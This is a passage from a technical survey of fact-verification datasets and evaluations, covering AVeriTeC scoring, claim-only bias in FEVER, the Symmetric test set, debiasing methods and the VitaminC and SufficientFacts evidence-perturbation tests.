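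Lin and colleagues had five annotators label the same claims, and they agreed more often than FEVER's had, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.7934. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better data, because the project's nine workers all came from one university and were trained by the researchers, so they may have learned to make the same choices. When Lin and colleagues reviewed 700 claims, they found the label and evidence correct in 84.4%, which is lower than the figure reported for FEVER.

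### Claims that people actually made

All the claims in FEVER, HoVer, FEVEROUS and CFEVER began as text written for the dataset. AVeriTeC instead uses claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the dataset's original size as 4,568 claims. AVeriTeC's creators added 1,215 test claims for the 2024 competition and another 1,000 for 2025. Annotators took evidence from the web and could use only material available before the claim was made.

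AVeriTeC has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last covers claims that use facts selectively, a type of claim that Aly and colleagues acknowledge FEVEROUS leaves out. For example, in November 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, but an estimate for 2018 showed a rise of 3.4%. Because the evidence conflicts, neither "supported" nor "refuted" would be a fair verdict.

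The annotators recorded evidence as questions and answers. In the Griffith example, the questions include what total emissions were in 2007 and whether they rose after 2017. One annotator first rewrote the claim so that it made sense on its own. A second wrote the questions, answered them using the fact-checkers' article and the web, and gave a verdict. A third saw only the claim and these answers, and gave another verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps, and the claim was dropped if they also disagreed. This procedure tests whether the recorded evidence is enough to reach the verdict, which FEVER's annotation did not do for each claim.

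Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so AVeriTeC's labels are uneven. In the 2025 test set, 71.9% of the claims are refuted, 22.2% are supported, and the other two verdicts make up the remaining 6%. A system that always answered "refuted" would reach nearly 72% label accuracy. Accuracy on AVeriTeC therefore needs to be broken down by verdict or accompanied by a score that also requires evidence.

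### Scoring evidence without exact sentences

Every system tested on FEVER searches the same copy of Wikipedia, so the scoring program can check whether a system returned a particular sentence. AVeriTeC uses evidence from the web, where two systems may find the same fact on different sites and in different words. Its score, like FEVER's, counts a correct verdict only if the evidence is adequate, but it has to measure adequacy by comparing texts.

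The 2024 competition made that comparison with METEOR, a measure of word overlap designed for machine translation. The scoring program took a system's first ten question-answer pairs and matched them one to one with the annotators' pairs to maximize the total METEOR score. It then divided the total by the number of annotators' pairs. If the result was below 0.25, the system scored zero on the claim, even if its verdict was correct.

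Suppose the annotators wrote three pairs and the system's best matches score 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The average is 0.27, so a correct verdict earns the point. If different wording reduced the 0.3 to 0.2, the average would be 0.23 and the same correct verdict would earn nothing.

Twenty-one teams entered in 2024, and 18 beat the baseline score of 0.11. Teams could use any model and search either the web or a collection of documents from the organisers. The winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 0.63 with GPT-4o. HUMANE came second with 0.57, using openly available Llama models.

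The winner's score was 0.73 on refuted claims and 0.64 on supported ones, but only 0.19 on conflicting evidence and 0.12 on not enough evidence. Some teams ignored the two rarer verdicts, and one, Papelo, prevented its system from giving them. People also read a sample of the evidence and gave their own verdicts. Where they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had answered "refuted" in 60.3% of cases. Guessing "refuted" is often right in a dataset with many false claims, but it would be a serious fault in a system that has to recognise when evidence is missing.

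Schlichtkrull and colleagues also compared METEOR scores with human readers' ratings of 278 pieces of retrieved evidence and found almost no correlation. The rank correlation was 0.005 for coverage of the annotators' evidence and 0.008 for relevance to the claim, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. In one case, the retrieved evidence scored highly because its wording was similar to the annotators' evidence, even though it gave different numbers that contradicted it. Repeating each question twice raised the baseline's evidence score by two points. The teams with the highest scores still generally did well in the human evaluation, so the 2024 ranking is more trustworthy than the decision on any particular claim.

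The 2025 competition replaced METEOR with Ev2R, which uses a language model as the judge. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, explain that Ev2R breaks evidence into atomic facts, each a single small statement. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the annotators' evidence supports, and recall is the share of the annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports. If the annotators recorded four facts and the system's evidence supports three, recall is 0.75.

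The competition scored evidence only on recall, so that systems wouldn't lose points for useful background that the annotators had left out. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a correct verdict counts only if the evidence score is above a set threshold.

Akhtar and colleagues report that Ev2R agrees better with human ratings than earlier measures do. It should also detect when two similar sentences give different numbers. But it can still penalise valid evidence that differs from the annotators' evidence, a problem they use to justify the new measure. In their example, two pieces of evidence help establish how much alcohol South Africans drink compared with people elsewhere. One ranks the country ninth of 53 in Africa, and the other gives consumption per person as 7.1 litres. METEOR may penalise either one for not resembling the other. Under Ev2R's definition of recall, the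 figure in litres still doesn't support the fact that South Africa ranked ninth, so a system that finds the figure when the annotators used the ranking can lose the point.

### What the competition scores can be compared with

The 2025 organisers also restricted the systems. Most 2024 entries had depended on large commercial models, which were expensive and could change without notice. Entries in 2025 had to run on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory and average no more than one minute per claim. They could use only openly available models while answering and had to search the organisers' documents. The organisers ran the systems themselves on the 1,000 new claims.

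Seven teams took part and six beat the baseline. CTU AIC won with a score of 0.3317. The same team had scored 0.50 in 2024 with GPT-4o, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the models, time limit, claims and evidence measure had all changed. The 2025 score also isn't a measure of how well an unrestricted system would have done that year.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which changed the task again, this time to verifying claims that combine images and text. HUMANE won with a score of 0.5455 against a baseline of 0.1136, and every entry beat the baseline. That score is the latest in the series, but it comes from a new dataset. For text-only claims, the 2025 result is the more relevant reference point, and a fair comparison with it requires the same test set and evidence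 measure.

### A fixed corpus or the open web

A test on the open web is closer to a fact-checker's work, since the system has to cope with whatever a search returns. But it is hard to repeat, because the same system may receive different evidence a month later as search results change and pages disappear. Commercial search also costs money, which the organisers of the 2024 competition gave as their reason for providing a document collection called the knowledge store.

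The store held an average of 955 documents per claim in 2024. The organisers gathered them with web searches based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers. They also included the annotators' own sources, and searched with altered names, dates and events to add plausible but irrelevant pages. Using the store makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but it also makes retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because a real fact-checking system doesn't start with documents collected by people who already knew the answer.

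The store can also make the task harder by accident. Papelo found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the software that extracts text from web pages had failed on at least one of the annotators' sources. A store built around one line of reasoning may lack the documents needed for another. Papelo searched Google instead and came fifth with a score of 0.48, so open search remained competitive.

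With both approaches, a system can find a professional fact-check of the claim and copy its verdict without weighing any evidence. AVeriTeC's date limit is meant to prevent this, but in 2024 an error in the date formats let pages published after the limit, including the fact-checks, into the store for some of the 1,215 new test claims.

Average scores were 0.30 on the affected part of the test set and 0.27 on the original 1,000 claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues concluded that the error had not greatly favoured any group of teams, partly because a system that used Google had also improved. The effect may still have been uneven, as CTU AIC, one of the teams that noticed the problem, scored 0.55 on the affected part and 0.45 on the rest. Some of that difference could come from the claims themselves, since a larger share of the new ones were refuted. The organisers later released a corrected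 store, and papers that use the 2024 data should state which version their systems searched.

Cleaning the store does not remove fact-checks from a language model's training data. The 2025 test claims all date from 2024, so the models in that competition were less likely to have been trained on fact-checks of them. This protection weakens as newer models are trained on later text. Testing a model on claims without evidence can help reveal the problem, although, as on FEVER, correct answers can have other causes.

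A fixed corpus also suits robustness tests, because a tester can run a system, change one document and run it again with everything else the same. On the open web, search results might change between the two runs, and planting false pages could mislead real readers. A saved copy of web documents, such as the knowledge store, allows a controlled test with more realistic text than Wikipedia provides.

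### Matching the dataset to the test

| What the test should include | Dataset | Evidence corpus | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts spread over several pages | HoVer | Wikipedia | Only two verdicts, and often puzzle-like claims |
| Tables combined with text | FEVEROUS | Whole Wikipedia pages | Few NEI claims |
| Specialised knowledge | SciFact | Scientific abstracts | Curated evidence |
| A language other than English | CFEVER | Chinese Wikipedia introductions | Most claims need only one page |
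| Claims made in public life | AVeriTeC | Web documents | Mostly refuted claims, and scores that depend on the year's rules |

None of these datasets tests robustness to false evidence as it stands. Shah points out that FEVER, FEVEROUS, SciFact and AVeriTeC all provide clean and complete evidence, and that none measures what happens when the evidence gets worse. In AVeriTeC, the annotators' questions and answers are clean and complete, but the knowledge store is less so, because it includes pages from Reddit and Quora and many documents with no usable text. Still, nobody has deliberately falsified the store's documents, so a tester who wants to measure resistance to false evidence has to alter them.

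Shah did this with a different collection of professionally checked claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was 80.00% accurate with the original evidence in English. Accuracy fell to 55.79% when Shah removed some of the sentences closest to the claim, and to 22.11% when Shah instead altered important details in the same proportion of those sentences. Altering more of the sentences lowered it to 16.84%.

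The correct answer for nearly all the English claims was "refuted", so accuracy in this experiment is largely the rate at which the model gave that answer. A verifier that follows its evidence should stop answering "refuted" if the altered text no longer contradicts the claim. The drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model was not robust to altered evidence, but it does not show that the model misinterpreted that evidence.

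## Testing whether the claim alone gives away the verdict

A verifier trained on FEVER can score well without using the evidence if a claim's wording predicts its label. To test for this, researchers train a claim-only model, which receives no evidence, and compare its accuracy with chance. If it does better than chance, they look for the phrases responsible and then build a test set in which those phrases don't predict the label. Schuster and colleagues did all of this for FEVER in 2019, and most later work on the problem uses their test set.

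### Accuracy without evidence

The claim-only BERT reached 61.7% on FEVER's development set, where chance is 33.3%. NSMN, the verifier from the leading system in the 2018 competition, reached 69.7% with evidence, only eight points more.

That gap understates how much good evidence can contribute. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained RoBERTa with and without evidence. It scored 61.50% on the claims alone, almost the same as BERT, but 88.93% with evidence. When they left out the NEI claims, it scored 79.09% and 92.24%. A two-label test therefore makes claim-only models look stronger, partly because random guessing would now score 50%.

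A claim-only model may succeed because it has learned which phrases go with which labels, or because it learned the facts in pretraining. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so its score could reflect either. Schuster and colleagues therefore tested InferSent, an older sentence classifier, and varied only its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. One version used GloVe embeddings, which are learned from large amounts of ordinary text and can carry some knowledge of the world, and the other started with random embeddings.

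The claim-only InferSent model reached 57.3% accuracy with GloVe embeddings and 54.1% with random ones. Removing the outside knowledge in GloVe therefore lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. The random version was still almost 21 points above chance, a gain it could only have learned from FEVER's own claims. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason for claim-only success, which is reasonable for a model like InferSent. But GloVe stores far less about the world than a large language model does, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger contribution from parametric knowledge in newer verifiers.

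### Finding the phrases responsible

The obvious way to find telltale phrases is to calculate how often each one occurs with a particular label. This favours rare phrases, because one that occurs twice, both times in Refuted claims, gets a perfect 100% but can hardly affect a model's accuracy. Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, the formula is:

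LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log [ p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) ]

Here p(*w*, *l*) is the number of times the phrase *w* occurs in claims with the label *l*, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset. The fraction compares how common the label is when the phrase is present, p(*l* | *w*), with how common it is overall, p(*l*).

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 two-word phrases, 20,000 of them in Refuted claims, so that p(*l*) is 0.2. The phrase "did not" occurs 500 times, including 400 times in Refuted claims. Then p(*l* | *w*) is 0.8, four times the overall rate, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Multiplying this by p(*w*, *l*), which is 400 divided by 100,000, or 0.004, gives an LMI of about 0.0055. A phrase that occurs only five times, always in Refuted claims, has an LMI of about 0.00008. A common phrase such as "in the" has an LMI of zero if 20% of its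 occurrences are in Refuted claims, because that matches the overall rate and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

In the real training data, "did not" had the highest LMI for Refuted, at 0.001478, and 83% of its occurrences were in Refuted claims. In the development data, its LMI was 0.001038 and the share was 90%. The LMI was lower because Refuted claims make up a third of the development set but only a fifth of the training set, so the phrase could not raise the share of Refuted claims as far above the base rate. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the phrase was a weaker clue.

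Most of the other top phrases for Refuted also express negation, including "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to". Annotators used these phrases to negate claims when altering them. The earlier claim that Labor Day was "incapable of honouring" workers has the same awkward style.

Clues to the other labels were weaker. Of the claims containing "least one", as in "at least one", 90% were Supported in the training set and 77% in the development set. The top phrases for NEI included the names Wyatt Earp and Will Ferrell, which didn't occur in the development claims, so learning them didn't help a model on that set. Schuster and colleagues estimate that telltale phrases may affect 34.3% of Refuted claims in the development set, 32.8% of Supported claims and 16.2% of NEI claims.

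### A test in which the claim carries no information

Deleting every claim that contains "did not" would leave many other clues in place, including some that nobody has found. Schuster and colleagues instead paired claims and evidence as in the earlier Aristotle example, so that every claim occurs once with each label. Another of their examples concerns the actor Tim Roth:

| Claim | Evidence | Right verdict |
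|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Original sentence, which calls him an English actor and director | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | New sentence, which calls him an American actor and director | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | New sentence (American) | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Original sentence (English) | Refuted |

A model that ignores the evidence must give the same verdict both times it receives a claim. It will be right once and wrong once for each claim, so it will get two of the four pairs right whatever rule it follows. In the notation above, p(*l* | *w*) is 0.5 for every phrase. Each evidence sentence also occurs once with each label, so a model can't succeed by reading only the evidence.

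The design also prevents a model from scoring well on parametric knowledge alone. A model that relies on stored knowledge that Roth is English will get only two of the four right. A high score therefore requires comparing the claim with the evidence, but a low score doesn't show whether the model relied on the claim's wording or on parametric knowledge.

The full Symmetric test set has 956 pairs, built from 99 Supported and 140 Refuted pairs in FEVER. Two people labelled a random sample of 285 pairs and were free to choose NEI. They agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases and reported typos or small grammatical mistakes in 2%.

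Schuster and colleagues tested NSMN, BERT and ESIM, an earlier inference model. This table gives their accuracy on ordinary Supported and Refuted claims and on the newly created pairs:

| Model | Ordinary FEVER claims | New symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

BERT had the highest accuracy on ordinary claims and also the largest drop, nearly 28 points. VitaminC, the 2021 dataset from Schuster and colleagues, extends the symmetric design.

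### How much of the drop comes from the test

The accuracies in the right-hand column appear to leave out the original FEVER pairs. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the Symmetric set as 717 pairs, 379 Supported and 338 Refuted, which are the numbers left after removing the 239 originals from the 956.

Leaving out the original pairs breaks the symmetry. Without the first row of the Tim Roth table, the claim that he is English occurs only once, as Refuted. A model that always gave original claims their FEVER labels would get every pair with an original claim wrong, and could get only half of the pairs with new claims right. Its accuracy would be one in three on the 717 pairs, compared with one in two on the full set. NSMN had labelled all the original pairs correctly, so adding them back would raise its score from 58.7% to about 69%.

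Schuster and colleagues drew only on claim-evidence pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, so that they could measure how far its accuracy fell. These pairs may be unusually rich in claims whose wording points to the right label, which would make the reversed versions unusually misleading. This probably isn't the main explanation for the drops, because BERT and ESIM played no part in the selection and their accuracy fell even further. But models trained on the same data tend to get the same items right, so the selection may have affected BERT and ESIM too.

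None of the 717 pairs is labelled NEI, so a model trained on all three labels is wrong whenever it answers NEI. When Xu and colleagues trained BERT without NEI claims, it reached 72.08% on these pairs, almost 14 points above the 2019 result. Some of the original drop may therefore have come from models that answered NEI to unfamiliar evidence. Even so, 72% is far below the 92% that Thorne and Vlachos's RoBERTa reached on ordinary claims with two labels.

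The test is also small, with only 717 pairs. Sampling error alone could move an accuracy of 58% by almost four points in either direction, and the pairs aren't independent because they come in groups of three. People wrote the new evidence by hand, and some of it is unlike anything in Wikipedia, such as a sentence stating that Magic Johnson "played for the Giants and no other team". A verifier might fail on such a sentence because its style is unfamiliar. The two labellers had little trouble with the new evidence, though, and a usable verifier should be able to handle a plain sentence in an unfamiliar style.

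A later release of the Symmetric data has 1,420 pairs, which *ProoFVer* (2021) describes as split into a development set of 708 and a test set of 712. Both numbers are divisible by four, which suggests that this version contains complete groups of four. Thorne and Vlachos's BERT scored 74.77% on this release with no special training. *IBADR* (2023) treats the two releases as separate tests, which is sensible because a "Symmetric" accuracy means little without the version and the labels used in training.

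### Changing how a model learns from biased data

Schuster and colleagues considered a large symmetric training set too expensive to write, so they reweighted the existing training claims. Suppose 100 claims contain "did not", of which 80 are Refuted, 10 Supported and 10 NEI. If each Supported or NEI claim counts eight times, every label has a total weight of 80 and the phrase no longer predicts the label. Real claims contain many overlapping phrases, so they set all the weights together. Reweighting reduced the weighted share of "did not" claims labeled Refuted from 83% to 35%, close to the one-third expected with three labels.

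Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6%, but lowered it on ordinary claims from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM's accuracy rose 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs and fell 4.8 points on ordinary claims. Some loss is expected because the development claims contain the same clues as the training claims, so a model that stops using those clues loses the correct answers that depended on them.

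*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) identifies biased examples with a claim-only model instead of a list of phrases. In its first method, product of experts, the claim-only model and the main model each assign a probability to every verdict. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each verdict and rescales the products to add up to 1. It then trains the main model to reduce the error of this combined prediction.

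Suppose there are two verdicts, and the claim-only model gives Refuted a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.6. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.54 for Refuted and 0.04 for Supported, which become 0.93 and 0.07 after rescaling. The main model changes little if Refuted is correct, because the combined error is small, and a lot if Supported is correct, because the error is large. The main model therefore learns mostly from claims whose wording is uninformative or misleading. After training, the researchers discard the claim-only model.

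The second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's error on each example by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the claim-only model gives to the correct verdict. An example therefore counts for 1% of its normal weight if *p* is 0.9 and 81% if *p* is 0.1. BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test rose from 56.49% to 64.02% with this method and to 66.25% with product of experts.

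Debiased focal loss lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by almost three points, while product of experts did not appear to lower it (86.46%, up from 85.99%). *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) later reported 84.46% for the same product-of-experts model, which would mean a small loss. In an independent comparison, *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) averaged five runs and found 86.50% with product of experts and 86.15% without it. The method therefore seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims little or not at all.

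Both methods require the researcher to know in advance that the bias lies in the claim. Sanh and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the claim-only model with TinyBERT, a very small model trained on the same data as the main one. They expected its limited capacity to make it learn mainly shortcuts, whatever those were. BERT's symmetric accuracy rose from 55.13% to 59.95%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The method is convenient because the researcher doesn't have to specify the bias, but on FEVER it raised symmetric accuracy less and lowered ordinary accuracy more than product of experts with a claim-only model.

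### Adding contrasting examples

Lee and colleagues changed the training data instead. Their method, CrossAug, uses a language model to turn a Supported claim into a contrary one, for example by changing "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". Where possible, a program then makes the same substitution in the evidence. Combining the old and new claims with the old and new evidence gives four pairs, as in the Tim Roth table.

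CrossAug raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test set from 58.77% to 68.90% and lowered its accuracy on the ordinary one by 0.8 points. Adding only the altered evidence raised symmetric accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 2.2 for adding only the new claims. Lee and colleagues conclude that the most useful training examples keep the claim fixed and change the evidence, so that the claim's wording can't explain the change in label.

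Some of this gain may have come from making the training data resemble the test. But CrossAug also raised accuracy from 40.81% to 44.17% on Fool Me Twice, a dataset of claims collected through a game, which suggests a more general benefit. Product of experts did better there, at 46.69%. Simple substitutions are hard to apply when a claim depends on several passages. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) addresses this with a method for writing contrasting examples that preserves the logical links between the passages.

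Thorne and Vlachos trained models further on about 700 pairs from the later Symmetric release. BERT's accuracy on the held-out symmetric pairs rose from 74.77% to 87.07%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.88% to 78.82%. The extra pairs included no NEI claims, so the model partly lost what it had learned about that label. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parameters most important for the original task, reduced the drop on FEVER. With it, BERT scored 85.11% on the symmetric pairs and 82.23% on FEVER.

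Mixing the same pairs into the ordinary training data did not lower BERT's or RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER. BERT gained only 4.5 points on the symmetric test, but RoBERTa improved from 78.34% to 87.03% from adding a few hundred well-chosen examples. The training and test pairs came from the same project, however, so the models may also have learned its style of writing.

### Subtracting the claim's influence

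Xu and colleagues' method, CLEVER, corrects the verdict after training instead of changing the training itself. They train one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtract the second model's output from the first's. The method is counterfactual because it accounts for what the output would have been if the model had received only the claim.

In one example, the claim and the evidence both list US states that allow electrocution, but one list includes Idaho where the other has Virginia. The model with evidence assigned probabilities of 0.89 to Supported and 0.11 to Refuted, while the claim-only model assigned 0.98 and 0.02. Subtracting the claim-only probabilities leaves −0.09 for Supported and +0.09 for Refuted, so the final verdict is Refuted, which is correct. The evidence had moved the prediction toward Refuted, but not far enough to outweigh the claim's influence.

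CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy on the 717 symmetric pairs from 72.08% to 84.73%, the largest gain among the methods that Xu and colleagues compared. The test may favour CLEVER's approach of subtracting the claim-only prediction. Each original claim appears there only with the opposite of its FEVER label, so the subtraction will often push the model towards the right answer. The advantage is even greater on FEVER-Hard, which Xu and colleagues built from claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. With two possible verdicts, reversing that model's predictions would score 100%, so CLEVER's 90.17% on FEVER-Hard does little to show that it improves the use of evidence.

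Xu and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction can do harm by removing useful information when a claim contains no obvious bias. Their main comparison covers only test sets designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary claims. Later work, such as *Causal Walk* (2024), has also applied causal methods to claims that need several pieces of evidence.

The results for BERT are easiest to compare as changes from each study's own baseline:

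| Remedy | Symmetric accuracy | Ordinary FEVER accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 58.3% to 61.6% | 86.2% to 84.6% |
| Debiased focal loss | 56.49% to 64.02% | 85.99% to 83.07% |
| Product of experts | 56.49% to 66.25% | 85.99% to 86.46% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 55.13% to 59.95% | 85.61% to 81.97% |
| CrossAug | 58.77% to 68.90% | 86.15% to 85.34% |
| Further training on symmetric pairs (later release) | 74.77% to 87.07% | 86.88% to 78.82% |
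| The same with elastic weight consolidation | 74.77% to 85.11% | 86.88% to 82.23% |
| Subtraction (trained without NEI) | 72.08% to 84.73% | Not in the main comparison |

Among methods that don't train on human-written symmetric pairs, product of experts and CrossAug have the best results. Both raised accuracy by about ten points with little downside, and both also helped on Fool Me Twice. But two-thirds accuracy on a two-label test was still poor, and all of these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

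### Real claims and newer models

Claims that people made in public also contain clues to their verdicts. Thorne and Vlachos trained RoBERTa on two collections of such claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, and on both it did slightly better without the accompanying text. On MultiFC, it scored 46.02% from the claim alone and 44.83% with the text. They point out that the text in these datasets isn't proper evidence, so it helps a model less.

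Researchers disagree about whether this bias is worse in real claims than in FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos consider FEVER's bias more troublesome because it comes from annotators' shortcuts, while the clues in real claims reflect political viewpoints. Xu and colleagues suspect that real claims are more biased because, besides any clues in the phrasing, a name such as Donald Trump may become associated with falsehood. Such an association may help a model predict fact-checkers' verdicts, but it can't establish whether a particular claim is true.

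There is little direct evidence on whether the large language models of 2025 and 2026 rely on a claim's phrasing. No symmetric test of these models appears to have been published, and recent experiments that withhold the evidence mostly test the model's memory. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, gave a definite verdict from memory on about half of the claims and answered "Not Enough Evidence" on the rest. A model that relied heavily on phrasing might have given definite verdicts more often, but because Llama could abstain, the result is hard to compare with tests that force a choice.

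*Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) reports that GPT-4o performed poorly without evidence on two groups of PolitiFact claims, one about voting and one related to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The model's accuracy on FEVER claims without evidence was nearly 89% in the test by Li and colleagues described earlier. FEVER's popular subjects and distinctive phrasing may both contribute to the difference.

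The claim-only results of Leite and colleagues, given earlier, offer a rough way to separate the two. Training on FEVER raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, another older model, by 7.5 points. That gain probably came partly from clues in FEVER's wording and partly from practice at the task. Even without this training, the model may have rejected some claims because they sounded odd. A claim-only test about invented people and places would be more informative, because a model could not have memorized the facts and any accuracy above chance would have to come from the wording.

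## Testing whether the verdict follows the evidence

Another way to test whether a verifier uses its evidence is to keep the claim the same and change the evidence. A verifier that ignores the evidence will repeat its verdict, whether that verdict came from the claim's wording or from parametric knowledge. Researchers have tried three kinds of change. Altering the decisive fact should reverse the verdict, and removing it should change the verdict to NEI. When the evidence is degraded less selectively, for example by deleting random sentences, the correct verdict depends on what is left.

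These tests mostly imitate ordinary events, such as an update to a page or a sentence that the retriever missed, but they are not sharply distinct from attacks. Liu and colleagues list one of the omission tests described below among attacks on evidence, although it was designed to find out how much evidence a verifier treats as sufficient.

### Changing one fact

VitaminC, the 2021 dataset from Schuster and colleagues, takes its changed facts from Wikipedia's edit history. They collected revisions of the 5,000 most viewed English pages, the pages linked from those, and every page in FEVER, and later added pages about COVID-19. Many of the roughly 200 million revisions only corrected grammar, formatting or style. One edit changed "more stringent actions" to "more drastic actions", which doesn't affect the truth of any likely claim. A BERT classifier picked out the edits most likely to change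 a fact, and annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found a factual change in 107,056 (35%).

Where possible, annotators then wrote two opposed claims for each factual change. The old sentence supports one claim and refutes the other, and the new sentence does the reverse. In January 2010, for example, an editor changed the estimated population of Beaverton, Oregon, from 86,205 to 91,757. The old sentence refutes the claim that more than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, and the new one supports it. A claim that fewer than 90,000 people live there would have the opposite labels. Schuster and colleagues told annotators to avoid copying exact values, so a verifier has to compare 90,000 with the number in the sentence rather than just match words.

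The Beaverton example also shows that real revisions can leave a passage inconsistent. Both versions describe the population as almost 14% above the 2000 census figure of 76,129. That is roughly right for the old estimate, which is 13.2% higher, but the new one is 20.5% higher. The editor evidently updated the population and forgot the percentage. A verifier that used the percentage would calculate a population below 87,000 and reject a claim that the dataset labels Supported.

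Some edits add or delete a fact without contradicting anything. For these, annotators wrote a single claim, which is labeled NEI when paired with the version that doesn't settle it. The real revisions produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Because these revisions mostly concern numbers and other facts that change often, Schuster and colleagues added 163,180 pairs by having annotators rewrite FEVER evidence as for the Symmetric test set.

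### What training on revisions improves

ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT, changed its verdict in only 56% of contrastive cases when trained on FEVER alone, and in 86% when trained on both FEVER and VitaminC. Schuster and colleagues also tested a larger version, ALBERT-xlarge. The first row below gives the share of FEVER claims whose verdict changed when contrasting evidence replaced the original, and the other rows give accuracy.

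| Test | Base, FEVER only | Base, FEVER and VitaminC | Xlarge, FEVER only | Xlarge, FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes on contrastive evidence | 55.53% | 85.89% | 64.59% | 90.94% |
| Real Wikipedia revisions | 54.78% | 86.26% | 58.56% | 88.87% |
| Symmetric test set | 81.18% | 91.57% | 87.08% | 94.80% |
| FEVER 2.0 adversarial claims | 62.01% | 68.80% | 72.58% | 80.94% |
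| Claims with trigger words | 3.33% | 72.04% | 32.80% | 65.59% |
| ANLI | 32.94% | 38.50% | 36.03% | 40.31% |
| Ordinary FEVER | 95.07% | 94.24% | 96.47% | 96.05% |

The gains in the first three rows arise partly because VitaminC's training data contains pairs made in much the same way as the test pairs. The FEVER 2.0 claims, which competitors wrote to defeat FEVER-trained systems, are a better check. Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data raised ALBERT-xlarge's accuracy on them by more than eight points. The 10% gain in the paper's abstract matches a model trained on VitaminC alone, which reached 82.51% on the adversarial claims but only 75.99% on ordinary FEVER. The combined training is therefore the more useful comparison.

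The trigger-word set has only 186 claims, and its results vary widely. ANLI contains inference problems that people wrote to mislead earlier models. It has three labels, so 40% accuracy is still not far above chance.

Adding VitaminC also gives a model far more training data, which could improve accuracy regardless of what the data contains. Schuster and colleagues therefore kept the training set at 100,000 examples and varied the mix of the two datasets. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric sets rose with VitaminC's share, so the contrasting evidence itself seems to help.

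### Removing a part that the verdict needs

Retrieved evidence is often accurate but incomplete. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether verifiers detect such gaps. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT separately on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, then gave them gold evidence that was missing either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as an adjective, adverb, number, date, prepositional phrase or subordinate clause. Deleting an optional part leaves the sentence grammatical and shouldn't turn support into refutation.

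One claim states that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence refutes this claim because it gives the year as 1935. Without the words "in 1935", the evidence sentence still names Dempster as the discoverer but gives no date, so the right verdict is "not enough information" (NEI).

The resulting test set, SufficientFacts, has 3,000 items that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence. After the deletion, the models all kept a definite verdict on 1,000 items, all predicted NEI on another 1,000, and disagreed on the rest. Three people then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough, without relying on their own knowledge of the subject. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.81.

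When all three models kept a definite verdict, people considered the evidence insufficient in 430 of the 1,000 cases. When all three switched to NEI, people agreed with them in 972. When the models were all wrong together, they had usually kept a verdict that the evidence no longer justified. Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of items from the three groups, so 43% is not the rate at which the models would make this mistake on a random sample of deletions.

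Removing whole sentences led to more unsupported verdicts than removing parts of sentences. For HoVer, where a claim depends on several pages, people judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 156 of the 200 cases in which a whole sentence had been removed and every model still gave a definite verdict. The figure was 55 of 200 when only part of a sentence had been removed.

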